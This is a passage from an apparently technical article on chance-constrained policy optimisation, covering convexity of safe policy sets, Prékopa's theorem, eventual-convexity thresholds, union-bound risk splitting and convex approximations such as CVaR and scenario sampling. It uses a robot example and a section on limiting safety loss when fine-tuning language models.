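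Mixing makes the average harm less variable. This helps when the cap is above the mean, because only an unusually high harm rate can exceed the cap. When the cap is below the mean, a policy can meet it only if its harm rate turns out unusually low, and mixing makes that less likely.

The two safe sets meet only at their end points and together cover every p. In *Structural Properties of Linear Probabilistic Constraints*, Henrion proves a general version of this relation in which the decision can be any vector. Under mild conditions, and up to a shift, the safe set for one limit is the mirror image of the complement (plus boundary points) of a second safe set. The second set has the opposite limit and a required probability of δ instead of 1 − δ.

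An operator who lets a policy run unless she is more than 95% sure that it breaks the cap is using δ = 0.95. This rule requires only a 5% chance of safety, which few people would ask for explicitly. Under it, she cannot assume that a blend of two permitted policies is also permitted.

Unlike a cap on known rates, the first limit also allows a mixture to be safe when no single action is. Sometimes a safe mixture needs at least three actions. If the cap is 0.08 and there is a third action like the first two, no mixture of two actions is safe, but an even mixture of all three gives 0.078.

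These gains depend on independent errors. If the two harm rates have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the even mixture is 0.03√((1 + ρ)/2). With the cap at 0.09 and δ = 0.05, once ρ exceeds about 0.31, neither the even mixture nor any other is safe. Such correlation is likely if the operator tested both actions with the same faulty sensor or in the same unrepresentative building.

A simpler method replaces each harm rate with the upper bound μ(a) + zσ(a) and then applies the linear cap. For δ ≤ 1/2 this gives an inner approximation, because s(π) is at most the weighted average of the individual standard deviations. But it does not account for independent errors partly cancelling. In the example, the upper bound is 0.099 for both actions, so the method rejects every mixture.

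Feed costs show a similar effect. *Least-cost ration formulations for Holstein dairy heifers by using linear and stochastic programming* compared ways to allow for variable protein, with a target probability of 80% for meeting the protein requirement. The chance-constrained ration cost 3.5% more than one that ignored the variation, while two simpler methods, adjusting the requirement and adding a safety margin, cost 5.5% and 7.6% more.

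### Other distributions

The derivation relied on normality only to ensure that the standardised average harm has the same distribution for every mixture. Elliptical distributions, whose density depends on h only through (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), also have this property. They include multivariate versions of Student's t. Henrion proves that the safe set is convex for every elliptical distribution if δ < 1/2, and also at δ = 1/2 if the density is positive everywhere. Henrion credits the normal case to van de Panne and Popp and to Kataoka.

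Replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution changes only the multiplier z. For a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation as the normal, z falls from 1.645 to 1.36 at 95% probability and rises from 2.33 to 2.62 at 99%. The heavier tails therefore make the requirement looser at 95% but stricter at 99%.

Lagoa and co-authors extended the convexity result to log-concave densities that are symmetric about a point, again for δ up to 1/2. *On the convexity of probabilitistically constrained linear programs (1999)* proves convexity for one such case, uniform uncertainty over a symmetric convex set. Suppose the two harm rates are independent and uniform between 0 and 0.1. Each action alone has a 90% probability of staying under a cap of 0.09, and the even mixture has a 98% probability. At δ = 0.05, the safe set runs from p = 0.11 to p =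 0.89.

Without symmetry, log-concavity does not guarantee that the set of safe policies is convex. Suppose the two rates are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 0.05, and let δ = 0.4 and the cap be 0.046. Either action alone is safe because it meets the cap with probability 60.1%, but the even mixture is unsafe because it meets the cap with probability 54.9%. Prékopa's theorem does not apply here because it covers log-concave data added to a function of the decision, and in this problem the policy's probabilities multiply the uncertain rates.

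A small δ does not by itself guarantee convexity. In the sensor-and-alarm example, δ was only 0.05, but the uncertainty was over a few separate scenarios, so its distribution had no log-concave density.

Convexity doesn't guarantee easy computation either. Nemirovski points out that when the uncertain data are uniform over a high-dimensional box, the safe set is convex for δ ≤ 1/2, but the probability in the constraint is hard to compute precisely. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute it in time polynomial in the input size and the number of correct digits. Simulation gives a rough answer, but it takes a lot of computation when δ is very small. He regards the normal distribution as essentially the only general case that avoids both non-convexity and this computational problem.

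### When the distribution is unknown

An operator who knows only that the distribution belongs to some family can require the limit to hold for every member. The safe set is then the intersection of the members' safe sets, so it is convex if they all are. Nemirovski applies this to normal distributions whose mean and covariance can lie anywhere in a given convex set. Suppose the two mean harm rates in the example could each be up to 0.004 higher than estimated. The even mixture then gives 0.089 in the worst case and is still safe. If the rates could each be up to 0.006 higher, the even mixture gives 0.091 in the worst case, and no mixture is safe.

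If the operator knows only the distribution's mean and covariance, the constraint still has the form μ·π + κs(π) ≤ c. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, the multiplier κ is √((1 − δ)/δ). This is positive for every δ below 1, so the safe set is convex even when δ is above 1/2. But κ is large when δ is small. At δ = 0.05 it is 4.36, and the even mixture is safe only if the cap is at least 0.142.

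Sometimes the operator knows only that the rates are independent, along with the mean m(a) and a range m(a) ± r(a) for each. Nemirovski gives an inner approximation for this case, again a second-order cone constraint:

Σ_a π(a)m(a) + √(2 ln(1/δ)) √(Σ_a π(a)²r(a)²) ≤ c.

Consider actions whose harm rates are independent, lie between 0 and 0.1, and have means of 0.05. With δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding upper bound on the harm rate of an even mixture of two actions is 0.137, so the mixture fails a cap of 0.09. If each rate is either 0 or 0.1 with equal probability, the mixture does exceed the cap a quarter of the time. An even mixture of ten such actions has a bound of 0.089 and passes.

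Shen and Jiang (2021), in *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of a reference distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. An intersection of convex sets is convex, but this does not settle convexity here, because some distributions within distance r are irregular and their own safe sets need not be convex.

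They nevertheless prove that the safe set is convex if the reference is normal with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, δ is at most 1/2, and the distance between harm vectors x and y is the length of Σ^(−1/2)(x − y). The constraint is again μ·π + κs(π) ≤ c. The multiplier is the same for every policy, so a computer needs to find it only once. For a normal reference, their formula for it simplifies to

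κ = inf over 0 < δ′ < δ of [r + φ(z_δ) − φ(z_δ′)]/(δ − δ′),

where φ is the standard normal density and z_δ is the 1 − δ quantile. As r shrinks to zero, κ falls to the ordinary multiplier z.

Even a small radius has a noticeable effect. With δ = 0.05, κ is 1.79 for r = 0.001 and 2.15 for r = 0.01. In the example with the cap of 0.09, the even mixture is safe for the smaller radius, but no mixture is safe for the larger one. This is because an unfavourable distribution needs to differ from the reference only near the cap. The even mixture already breaks the cap with probability 3%, so raising this to 5% requires moving only 2% of the probability mass from just below the cap to above it.

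The result depends on a smooth reference distribution. If the operator centres the ball on her raw test results, optimising over the safe set is strongly NP-hard, as Shen and Jiang note, and the known exact formulations need integer variables. She can restore convexity by fitting a normal distribution to the results and centring the ball on that, but the guarantee then holds only if the true distribution is within r of the fitted one.

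### What more data does

Estimation error can leave the safe set empty even when every action's true harm rate is below the cap. In the example, no mixture stays under the 0.09 cap with more than 97% probability. If the operator requires 98%, the safe set is empty, although both mean rates are 0.05.

When a harm rate h is estimated from n independent trials, the standard deviation of the estimate is about √(h(1 − h)/n). A rate of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03 corresponds to about 53 trials. Running four times as many trials would halve the standard deviation. If the estimates stayed at 0.05, the upper bound on the harm rate of each action alone would then be 0.075 at δ = 0.05, and every mixture would be safe.

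The number of trials needed, n, depends on how far the harm rate is below the cap. An action with an estimated rate of h meets a cap c when n is at least z²h(1 − h)/(c − h)². For h = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 81 trials for a cap of 0.09 and about 1,285 for a cap of 0.06. An even mixture of two such actions needs half as many trials of each, so the total is the same. If the operator knows only the mean and covariance, the larger multiplier raises the requirement for the 0.09 cap from 81 trials to about 565.

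As data accumulate, the safe set approaches the set that the linear cap would give if the true harm rates were known. It need not grow at every step, because new results can raise an estimate. If every action's true rate is above the cap, the set eventually becomes empty and stays empty. When δ is above 1/2, more data can remove policies that were permitted only because their harm rates were uncertain. With δ = 0.95, a cap of 0.01 and estimates of 0.05, halving the standard deviations would leave no permitted mixture.

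The normal approximation is least reliable when harm is rare. If an action does no harm in 50 trials, its estimated harm rate is zero. Using that estimate in the formula for the standard deviation also gives zero, so the action appears to need no safety margin. But an action with a true harm rate of 5.8% would do no harm in 50 trials about 5% of the time.

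## One guarantee for several states at once

The requirements in the last two sections applied to each state separately. An operator may instead want one guarantee that covers every state. Suppose an insurer will inspect the warehouse next month and set a limit on expected harm in each corridor, but the operator has to choose the robot's policy now. Let T_s be the unknown limit, or tolerance, in state s, and let h_s(π) = Σ_a π(a|s)h(s,a) be the policy's expected harm there. The joint chance constraint is

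P(h_s(π) ≤ T_s for every state s) ≥ 1 − δ.

Expected harm is still linear in the action distribution. But the states now share one allowance for failure, so more harm in one corridor means less is allowed in the others. The safe set is no longer a product of separate sets, and whether it is convex depends on the joint distribution of the tolerances.

### Prékopa's theorem

In *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming*, András Prékopa started from a constraint of this kind. He noted that the probability on the left is rarely a concave function of the decision, but showed that its logarithm often is.

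A density f is log-concave if f(wx + (1 − w)y) ≥ f(x)^w f(y)^(1−w) for all points x and y and every weight w between 0 and 1. Prékopa's theorem says that the probabilities of convex sets then satisfy the same inequality. If A and B are convex and C is the set of all averages wa + (1 − w)b with a in A and b in B, then

P(C) ≥ P(A)^w P(B)^(1−w).

The original proof is long, but Prékopa's later *Logarithmic Concave Measures and Related Topics* gives a shorter one for classroom use, roughly as follows. Let f_A equal f on A and 0 elsewhere, and define f_B and f_C in the same way. Log-concavity gives f_C(wx + (1 − w)y) ≥ f_A(x)^w f_B(y)^(1−w), and it remains to show that the integrals of the three functions obey the same inequality.

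In one dimension, rescale f_A and f_B so that each has a peak of 1, and divide f_C by the matching product of powers. For any height z below 1, f_A is at least z on some interval, and so is f_B. At any average of a point from the first interval and a point from the second, f_C is at least z^w z^(1−w) = z. These averages fill an interval whose length is the weighted average of the two lengths. The integral of a function is the sum, over all heights, of the length on which the function reaches that height. So

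∫f_C ≥ w∫f_A + (1 − w)∫f_B ≥ (∫f_A)^w (∫f_B)^(1−w),

where the second step is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Undoing the rescaling multiplies both ends by the same number. In higher dimensions, one integrates out the coordinates one at a time, and each integration leaves log-concave functions that satisfy the same inequality.

To apply the theorem, let A(π) be the set of tolerance vectors t with t_s ≥ h_s(π) for every state s. This set is convex. Consider the policy that mixes π and ρ in every state with weights w and 1 − w. Because expected harm is linear, the mixture's set consists exactly of the averages, with the same weights, of vectors in A(π) and A(ρ). If π and ρ are both safe, the theorem implies that the mixture stays within tolerance in every state with probability at least (1 − δ)^w (1 − δ)^(1−w) = 1 − δ. The safe set is therefore convex for every δ.

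The tolerances can be dependent if their joint density is log-concave, as it is for normal tolerances with any correlation and for tolerances uniform over a convex set. The harm h_s can also be convex instead of linear, because a mixture is then no more harmful than the average of the policies it mixes.

As with a known cap, the safe set is non-empty exactly when it contains the policy that takes the least harmful action in every state.

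### Exponential tolerances

Suppose there are two corridors whose tolerances are independent and exponential with mean 0.1, and let δ = 0.1. A tolerance exceeds h with probability e^(−10h), so the requirement is

e^(−10h₁) e^(−10h₂) ≥ 0.9, or h₁ + h₂ ≤ −0.1 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0105.

The safe set is the intersection of a half-space with the set of possible policies, and a single limit applies to the combined harm from the two corridors. This limit is only about a tenth of the mean tolerance because low values are the most likely under an exponential distribution.

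If slow driving does harm 0.1% of the time and fast driving 2%, the probabilities p and q of driving fast in the two corridors must satisfy p + q ≤ 0.449. The robot can drive fast 44.9% of the time in one corridor and never in the other, or 22% of the time in both. If slow driving did harm 0.6% of the time, the harm probabilities in the two corridors would add up to at least 0.012. This is more than the guarantee allows, so the safe set would be empty.

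### Heavy-tailed tolerances

Now suppose harm is expected damage, which can exceed 1, and each tolerance exceeds h with probability 1/(1 + h), again independently. This distribution has a heavy tail and is not log-concave. With δ = 0.1, a policy is safe when (1 + h₁)(1 + h₂) ≤ 1/0.9. Policies with harms (1/9, 0) and (0, 1/9) both just meet this requirement. Their average has harm (1/18, 1/18) and stays within both tolerances with probability (18/19)², or about 0.8975, which is below the required 0.9.

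For every δ strictly between 0 and 1, two policies can each meet the requirement while their average violates it. Let x = δ/(1 − δ). The policies with harm (x, 0) and (0, x) both comply with probability exactly 1 − δ, but the product for their average is (1 + x/2)² = 1 + x + x²/4, which exceeds the limit of 1 + x.

The violation is small, at (1 − δ)δ²/(2 − δ)², or roughly δ²/4. At δ = 0.1 the average fails 10.25% of the time instead of 10%, and at δ = 0.01 it fails 1.0025% of the time instead of 1%. With two states, no blend of safe policies fails more often. With many states, an even blend of policies that each put all their harm in a different state fails at most 10.5% of the time at δ = 0.1. Few operators know the distribution of the tolerances well enough for such differences to matter. An operator who wants a strict guarantee can use the convex inner approximation h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.108, which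 lowers the largest harm allowed in one corridor by less than 3%.

An optimiser can lose more by getting stuck, as with the fragile brakes. Suppose each unit of expected damage the policy accepts brings a reward of 1 in the first corridor and 1.1 in the second. At (1/9, 0) the reward is 0.111. A small cut in expected damage in the first corridor allows only 0.9 times as much in the second, so the total reward falls and the optimiser can get stuck there. At (0, 1/9) the reward is 0.122, or 10% higher.

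Heavy tails alone do not cause the failure. If the probability that both tolerances hold is 1/(1 + h₁ + h₂), each tolerance has the same distribution as before, but the safe set is h₁ + h₂ ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which is convex for every δ. Such tolerances arise when both are exponential with the same unknown rate. They follow a multivariate Pareto distribution, which Prékopa gives as an example that satisfies Borell's weaker condition. With m states, this condition requires only that the density raised to the power −1/m be convex.

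### Convexity at high probabilities

Operators usually want 1 − δ close to 1, so it would often be enough for the safe set to be convex there. Henrion and Strugarek (2007), in *Convexity of chance constraints with independent random variables*, gave a test for this property, which they named eventual convexity. They consider requirements of the form

P(ξ_i ≤ g_i(x) for every i) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the ξ_i are independent random variables and the g_i are positive functions of the decision x. Uncertain tolerances take this form with ξ_s = 1/T_s and g_s = 1/h_s, provided that harm is never exactly zero.

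The test combines a property of g with a property of ξ. A positive function g is r-concave if

g(wx + (1 − w)y) ≥ [w g(x)^r + (1 − w) g(y)^r]^(1/r).

Ordinary concavity is the case r = 1, and log-concavity is the limit as r approaches 0. As r falls towards −∞, the condition weakens until it requires only that the value of g at an average of two points be at least the smaller of its values at those points. For negative r, the condition is equivalent to g^r being convex, so 1/h_s is (−1)-concave when h_s is linear.

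A density f is k-decreasing if t^k f(t) is strictly decreasing beyond some point t*, so f eventually falls faster than t^(−k). Henrion and Strugarek prove that the safe set is convex if, for some r > 0, each g_i is (−r)-concave, each ξ_i has an (r + 1)-decreasing density, and 1 − δ exceeds the largest of the probabilities F_i(t_i*). Here F_i is the distribution function of ξ_i, and t_i* is the point t* for its density.

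The decrease in the density makes F_i(z^(−1/r)) concave in z as long as z^(−1/r) is above t_i*. Because the ξ_i are independent, the joint probability is the product of the factors F_i(g_i(x)). No factor exceeds 1, so if the product is at least 1 − δ, every factor is too. A high enough 1 − δ therefore keeps every safe decision in the range where the concavity holds. Each factor is then log-concave between any two safe decisions, and so is the product.

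The heavy-tailed tolerances fail the test because 1/T has density 1/(1 + t)², and t²/(1 + t)² increases for all t > 0. Suppose instead that a tolerance exceeds h with probability 1/(1 + h²), which makes very low tolerances rarer. Then 1/T has density 2t/(1 + t²)², and t² times this density decreases beyond t* = √3. Since F(√3) = 3/4, the theorem guarantees a convex safe set when 1 − δ is above 0.75. Computing the curvature of the boundary directly shows that with two states the set is convex whenever 1 − δ is at least 0.25.

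Henrion and Strugarek found a similar gap in an example with two nonlinear functions. Their threshold is 0.921 for standard normal variables and 0.864 for exponential variables with any mean. Their plots for the normal case show that convexity begins between 0.6 and 0.7. The threshold depends on the distributions and on r but not on the particular functions g_i, so it has to guarantee convexity even for the least favourable functions.

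### Uncertain harm rates in several states

The harm rates may be uncertain instead of the tolerances. *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence* presents a closely related form, in which several requirements on random rewards must all hold together with a given probability, and each requirement is linear in the policy's occupancy measure.

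 The random rewards in that 2023 paper play the part that harm rates play here.

Suppose the harm rates in each state are normally distributed and independent of those in other states. For a single state, the safe set is convex when δ is at most 1/2, as shown in the previous section. For several states, the probability of meeting the cap c in every state is the product of the factors Φ(g_s(π)), where g_s(π) is the gap between the cap and the mean harm in state s, divided by the standard deviation there. The safe set defined by this product can be non-convex even if each factor alone gives a convex one.

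Henrion and Strugarek apply their test with r = 2. The standard normal density is 3-decreasing beyond √3, but g_s is guaranteed to be (−2)-concave only above u, the largest value over the states of 4‖μ‖λ_max/λ_min^(3/2). Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of mean rates, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. They therefore prove convexity when 1 − δ is above Φ(max(√3, u)). If u is below √3, the threshold for 1 − δ is 0.958.

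In an example with two states and a cap of 0.10, each state has two actions whose independent harm rates have means of 0.04 and 0.06 and standard deviations of 0.03. Then u is about 9.6, and the theorem applies only if δ is below 10⁻²¹. But a policy's probabilities sum to 1 in each state, so subtracting 0.05 from the cap and every mean rate leaves the requirement unchanged. The means become −0.01 and 0.01, u falls to 1.89, and the theorem applies if δ is below about 0.03.

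An older result has a much lower threshold but needs a special covariance structure. Prékopa reports that the safe set is convex for every δ up to 1/2 if the rows of random coefficients are independent and normal and their covariance matrices are multiples of one another. The covariance condition can hold when a policy receives the same input in every state and so uses one action distribution for all of them, but not when it has a separate distribution in each state, because each row then involves different variables.

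### Newer thresholds

In *Convexity of chance constraints for elliptical and skewed distributions with copula structures*, Zhang and Lisser (2025) lowered the thresholds for random coefficients and allowed the rows to depend on one another. They describe the dependence with a copula, which combines separate distributions into a joint one. A copula is itself a joint distribution of variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. The strength of the dependence can vary with the decision.

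Their threshold is the largest of 1/2 and two probabilities for each row, one that makes g concave enough and one that makes the density fall fast enough. In the two-state example, their formula for r = 2 replaces the factor of 4 in u with 3. This lowers u to 1.41, below √3, so the threshold is 0.958. The new bound therefore guarantees convexity at δ = 0.04, where the old one does not.

Both bounds are far from tight here. Direct calculation shows that the logarithm of each factor is concave over the whole range of action distributions, so the safe set is convex for every δ. Zhang and Lisser remark that proven thresholds are often above 0.9, although convexity is visible from about 0.5. They explain that the usual proof shows that each row's probability is a concave function of the decision, which is more than a convex safe set requires. They call some of their thresholds "best" in the sense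 that no lower threshold works with this method of proof.

A required probability below the threshold is therefore not evidence of non-convexity. When the probability is below the threshold, Laguel, Van Ackooij and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convexity of Level-sets of Probability Functions*, suggest treating a computed solution as possibly only a local optimum, and either running the solver from several starting points or using a global solver.

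*Eventual convexity for separable chance constraints with skewed generalized hyperbolic random variables* (Zhang and Lisser, 2026) extends the test to skewed distributions. A generalized hyperbolic variable is a normal variable whose mean and variance both depend on a random factor. The family includes skewed versions of Student's t. Unless the tails are as heavy as those of a t distribution, the density is k-decreasing for every k, so the test works for any r. For a symmetric t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, r must be below ν. If the t distribution is skewed to the right, the proof covers only r below ν/2. The results apply when the tolerances are uncertain but not when the harm rates are, because the skewness of the average harm would then change with the policy.

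In their example with two independent variables and r = 1, the densities are 2-decreasing beyond 1.2730 and 1.7008. The corresponding probabilities are 0.9681 and 0.9626, so the threshold is 0.9681. A standard solver reached a solution in 9 to 12 steps at each of five required probabilities from 0.9731 to 0.9931. At 0.9881, it found the same solution from five starting points. All these probabilities are above the threshold, so the results are consistent with the theorem but don't show where convexity begins.

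### Splitting the allowed failure probability

A simpler approach avoids these conditions. The operator gives each state its own allowed failure probability δ_s, chosen so that the δ_s sum to at most δ. By the union bound, also called the Bonferroni inequality, the chance that at least one state fails is at most the sum of each state's chance of failing. Any policy that meets every state's limit is therefore safe, however the states depend on one another.

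With uncertain tolerances, each separate limit is a linear cap on h_s, as *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) notes for the general case in which only the right-hand side is random. A fixed split therefore gives a convex inner approximation for any distribution of the tolerances, including heavy-tailed and discrete ones. With normal harm rates, the approximation is convex if every δ_s is at most 1/2. It is again a product of separate sets, one per state, so a designer can project or optimise each state's action distribution on its own.

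In the exponential example, an even split gives each corridor a 5% allowance and a cap of −0.1 ln 0.95, or about 0.0051. If both corridors matter equally, the robot loses little, since it can drive fast 21.7% of the time in each instead of 22.5%. If speed has value in only one corridor, the cap there is about half what the joint constraint would allow.

Dependence can make the loss much larger. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026), which uses the even split as a baseline, points out that the union bound ignores dependence. Suppose ten corridors share one exponentially distributed tolerance with mean 0.1. The joint constraint allows expected harm of 0.0105 in every corridor, while an even split allows only 0.0010. If the slowest speed does harm 0.2% of the time, the joint constraint is easy to meet, but no policy satisfies the even split. *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation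 to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2024) reports that the union bound often left no feasible solution in its case studies.

When states are independent and δ is small, the bound itself is only slightly conservative. If δ = 0.1 is split evenly and every state uses its full share, the true chance of failure is at least 9.5%, however many states there are. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) cites a finding that the bound can remain conservative under independence even with the best split, which is consistent with this small gap.

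The operator can also choose the split together with the policy. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls this risk allocation because it treats the allowed failure probability as a resource to distribute where it is most useful. But *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that optimizing the split typically makes the problem intractable, so most users split evenly. Similarly, the constraints in *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) are convex when each has a fixed probability level but not when the levels are variables.

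The exponential example shows how choosing the split can make the set of permitted policies nonconvex. Giving the whole 10% to the first corridor permits harm of (0.0105, 0), and giving it to the second permits (0, 0.0105). The average of these two policies has a 5.13% chance of failure in each corridor. These chances add up to 10.26%, which is over the 10% limit, so no split permits the average policy, although the exact joint constraint does.

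For uncertain tolerances, the policies that at least one split permits form a convex set if each tolerance has a density that does not decrease between zero and its δ-quantile. The chance of failure in each state is then a convex function of harm over the relevant range, and so is the sum of these chances across states. Normal tolerances meet this condition when δ is at most 1/2, because their density rises up to the mean. Exponential tolerances never meet it, because their density falls everywhere above zero.

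## A language model allowed to get worse on a few safety prompts

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on new data. It can make the model better at a task but also less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit this damage with a chance constraint, which lets the model get worse on a small share of safety prompts but requires it to stay about as good as before on the rest.

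In this setting the prompt x is the state, a complete response y is the action, and the model is the policy. Each of n safety examples pairs a prompt x_i with a safe response y_i. The log-loss on an example is −log π(y_i|x_i), which grows as the safe response becomes less likely. If π₀ is the model before fine-tuning (the reference), the loss rises by

Δ_i = log π₀(y_i|x_i) − log π(y_i|x_i).

The constraint allows Δ_i to exceed a threshold τ on at most a share α of the examples. The randomness comes from drawing one of the n examples, each with probability 1/n, and α is the allowed failure probability.

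Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of examples that fail because a limit on the average rise in loss can still allow many failures. If the average rise may be at most 0.05, the loss can rise by 0.12 on 40% of the examples and not change on the others. With τ = 0.1, each rise of 0.12 is a failure, yet the model still meets the limit on the average.

### A union of convex sets

Taking exponentials turns Δ_i ≤ τ into

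π(y_i|x_i) ≥ e^(−τ) π₀(y_i|x_i).

This condition is linear in the policy, so each example defines a half-space. With τ = 0.1, the safe response must keep at least 90.5% of its original probability. The policies that pass every example form a convex set, because they are the intersection of these half-spaces with the convex set of all policies. The set is non-empty because the reference passes every example.

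If up to m of the n examples may fail, where m is αn rounded down, a policy is safe when it passes all the examples in some subset of size n − m. The policies that pass every example in a given subset form a convex set. The safe set is the union of these sets, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex.

Suppose α = 1/2, τ = 0.1, and there are two prompts. The reference gives each safe response a probability of 0.8, and a policy passes a prompt if it keeps that probability at 0.724 or more. The policies (0.8, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.8) each pass one prompt, so both are safe. Their average is (0.405, 0.405), which raises the loss by log(0.8/0.405), or about 0.68, on both prompts, so it fails both and is not safe.

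A blend of two policies passes every example that both policies pass, so it can fail on at most 2α of the examples. Blending more policies can be worse. Suppose ten policies each match the reference on 95% of the examples and give the safe response zero probability on the other 5%, and no two of them fail on the same example. Their even blend keeps 90% of the reference probability on every affected example. This raises the negative log-probability by 0.105, so the blend fails on half of all examples. An even blend of eleven such policies keeps 91%, which raises it by 0.095, and the blend passes on every example.

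### Any finite list of scenarios

The same geometry appears whenever the uncertain data can take only finitely many values, as in the earlier example of the faulty sensor and the broken alarm. Each scenario has a probability and a set of decisions that are acceptable if it occurs. A decision is safe if it is acceptable in every scenario of some group with total probability at least 1 − δ, so the safe set is a union with one piece for each such group. Prékopa's theorem does not apply because a distribution on finitely many values has no density. Lejeune (2010), in *Pattern Method for Probabilistic Programming Problems*, makes this point and adds that the resulting optimisation problems are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves all of them unless P = NP.

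Checking every group of scenarios that may fail is infeasible for long lists. With 100 equally likely scenarios and an allowance of 5%, there are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five that may fail. With 5,000 scenarios, there are about 10⁴²⁹ ways to choose the 250 that may fail.

In *An integer programming approach for linear programs with probabilistic constraints* (2008), Luedtke, Ahmed and Nemhauser studied the case in which several linear quantities must all reach random thresholds. With a single quantity, the problem is easy because the quantity only has to reach a quantile of its threshold, which is one linear constraint, as *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021) explains. With two or more quantities, Luedtke and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard even if all scenarios are equally likely, according to *Joint chance-constrained programs and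 the intersection of mixing sets* (2019).

The safety prompts fit this form. The quantities are the n probabilities π(y_i|x_i). Scenario i sets the threshold for the i-th probability to e^(−τ)π₀(y_i|x_i) and the thresholds for all the others to zero.

The problem is NP-hard in the worst case, but it can be easier when the policy treats each prompt separately. If the objective is a sum of one term per prompt, a designer can calculate the reward lost by protecting each prompt, sort the prompts by that loss, and leave the m prompts with the largest losses unprotected. If the prompts have unequal weights, choosing which ones to leave unprotected becomes the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but often manageable in practice. The choice becomes harder when the prompts interact, for example when a policy cannot tell some of them apart.

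The standard exact method adds a variable z_i for each scenario, equal to 1 if the scenario may fail and 0 if it must hold. For the safety prompts the constraints are

π(y_i|x_i) ≥ (1 − z_i) e^(−τ) π₀(y_i|x_i) and Σ z_i ≤ αn.

For fixed z the first constraint is linear, so a mixed-integer solver can search over the z_i. The solver first allows fractional values of z_i and uses the answer as a bound to discard whole branches of the search. In the two-prompt example it can set both z_i to 1/2. Each safe response then needs a probability of only 0.362, so the blend (0.405, 0.405) satisfies the relaxed constraints even though it fails on both prompts.

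*An Intersection Cutting Plane Algorithm for Chance-Constrained Programs with Finite Support* (2026) still lists weak bounds of this kind as a general problem. It and *A Unifying Convexification Framework for Chance-Constrained Programs with Finite Support* (2025) derive additional inequalities that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any safe ones. In *Presolve techniques for quasi-convex chance constraints with finite-support low-dimensional uncertainty*, Van Dessel and Glineur (2025) instead shorten the list of scenarios. When the uncertain data have two or three dimensions, they use geometry to prove in advance that some scenarios must hold or can be dropped. They warn that the difficulty otherwise "explodes with the number of scenarios".

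### Convex substitutes and their price

Most users replace the exact constraint with a convex one. Let F_i be the amount by which scenario i misses its requirement, so that F_i > 0 means failure. For the safety prompts, F_i = Δ_i − τ. The share of failures is the average of a step function that is 1 when F_i is positive and 0 otherwise. Nemirovski and Shapiro choose a non-decreasing convex function ψ that is never below the step function, and a scale t > 0, and require the average of ψ(F_i/t) to be at most α. The share of failures is then also at most α. If every F_i is a convex function of the decision, the new constraint is convex.

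The lowest such function, up to scaling of z, is the ramp ψ(z) = max(1 + z, 0). Any convex function that equals 1 at zero lies on or above its tangent there, which has the form 1 + az. The function must also be nonnegative, so it is at least max(1 + az, 0), which is the scaled ramp ψ(az).

Choosing the best scale t for the ramp gives a constraint on the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of F over the worst share α of cases. This average must be at most zero. Nemirovski notes that the constraint is easy to handle for a list of moderate length but can be intractable for continuous data.

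CVaR depends on the size of the failures, so the CVaR constraint can be much stricter than the exact one. Suppose there are 5,000 safety prompts, α = 0.05, τ = 0.1, and the reference gives every safe response a probability of 0.8. The exact constraint lets 250 safe responses fall to a probability of 0.01, which raises the loss on each of those prompts by 4.38. Under the CVaR constraint, the 250 largest values of F must sum to at most zero. If the other prompts stay at the reference, where F = −0.1, only five safe responses can fall that far. In the two-prompt example, the worst half is a single prompt, so the CVaR constraint requires both prompts to pass.

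An exponential function, ψ(z) = e^z, gives what Nemirovski and Shapiro call the Bernstein approximation. The exponential lies above the ramp, so this approximation is stricter. In the example with 5,000 prompts, it rules out a policy whose probability of a safe response falls to 0.01 on even one prompt. If the other prompts stay at the reference, the probability on that prompt can fall only to about 0.63.

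The exponential is useful when F is a sum of independent random terms, because the average of e^F is then the product of the averages for the separate terms. A computer can therefore evaluate the constraint without simulation, however small α is. The square-root formula given earlier for independent harm rates with known ranges is a simplified version of the exponential bound.

The remaining substitute is to draw N scenarios at random and enforce all of them. This needs only convexity in the decision and a way to sample. A theorem of Calafiore and Campi, which Nemirovski quotes, says that under mild conditions the optimal solution meets the original chance constraint with probability at least 1 − ε if

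N ≥ (2d/α) ln(12/α) + (2/α) ln(2/ε) + 2d,

where d is the number of decision variables. In a convex problem with d variables, at most d of the sampled constraints determine the optimum, which is why N grows with d. The guarantee covers only the optimal solution. Other decisions that satisfy all N scenarios may be unsafe.

For the robot with three speeds, two probabilities determine the third, so d = 2. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 747 samples. With 200 variables and α = ε = 0.01, Nemirovski and Shapiro get 285,063 samples. A million variables would require about 221 million samples at the same α and ε as the robot.

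They compared the exponential bound with enforced scenarios on a toy investment problem. The task is to divide a dollar among 65 assets so that the profit guaranteed with 95% probability is as high as possible. They estimated, with 99.9% confidence, that no portfolio can guarantee a profit above 7.99% at that probability.

| Method | Guaranteed profit | Measured chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|
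| Exponential bound | 5.86% | 0.2% |
| Exponential bound, tuned | 6.89% | 4.3% |
| 14,684 enforced scenarios | 5.57% | 0.1% |
| 550 enforced scenarios (tuned) | 6.74% | 4.0% |

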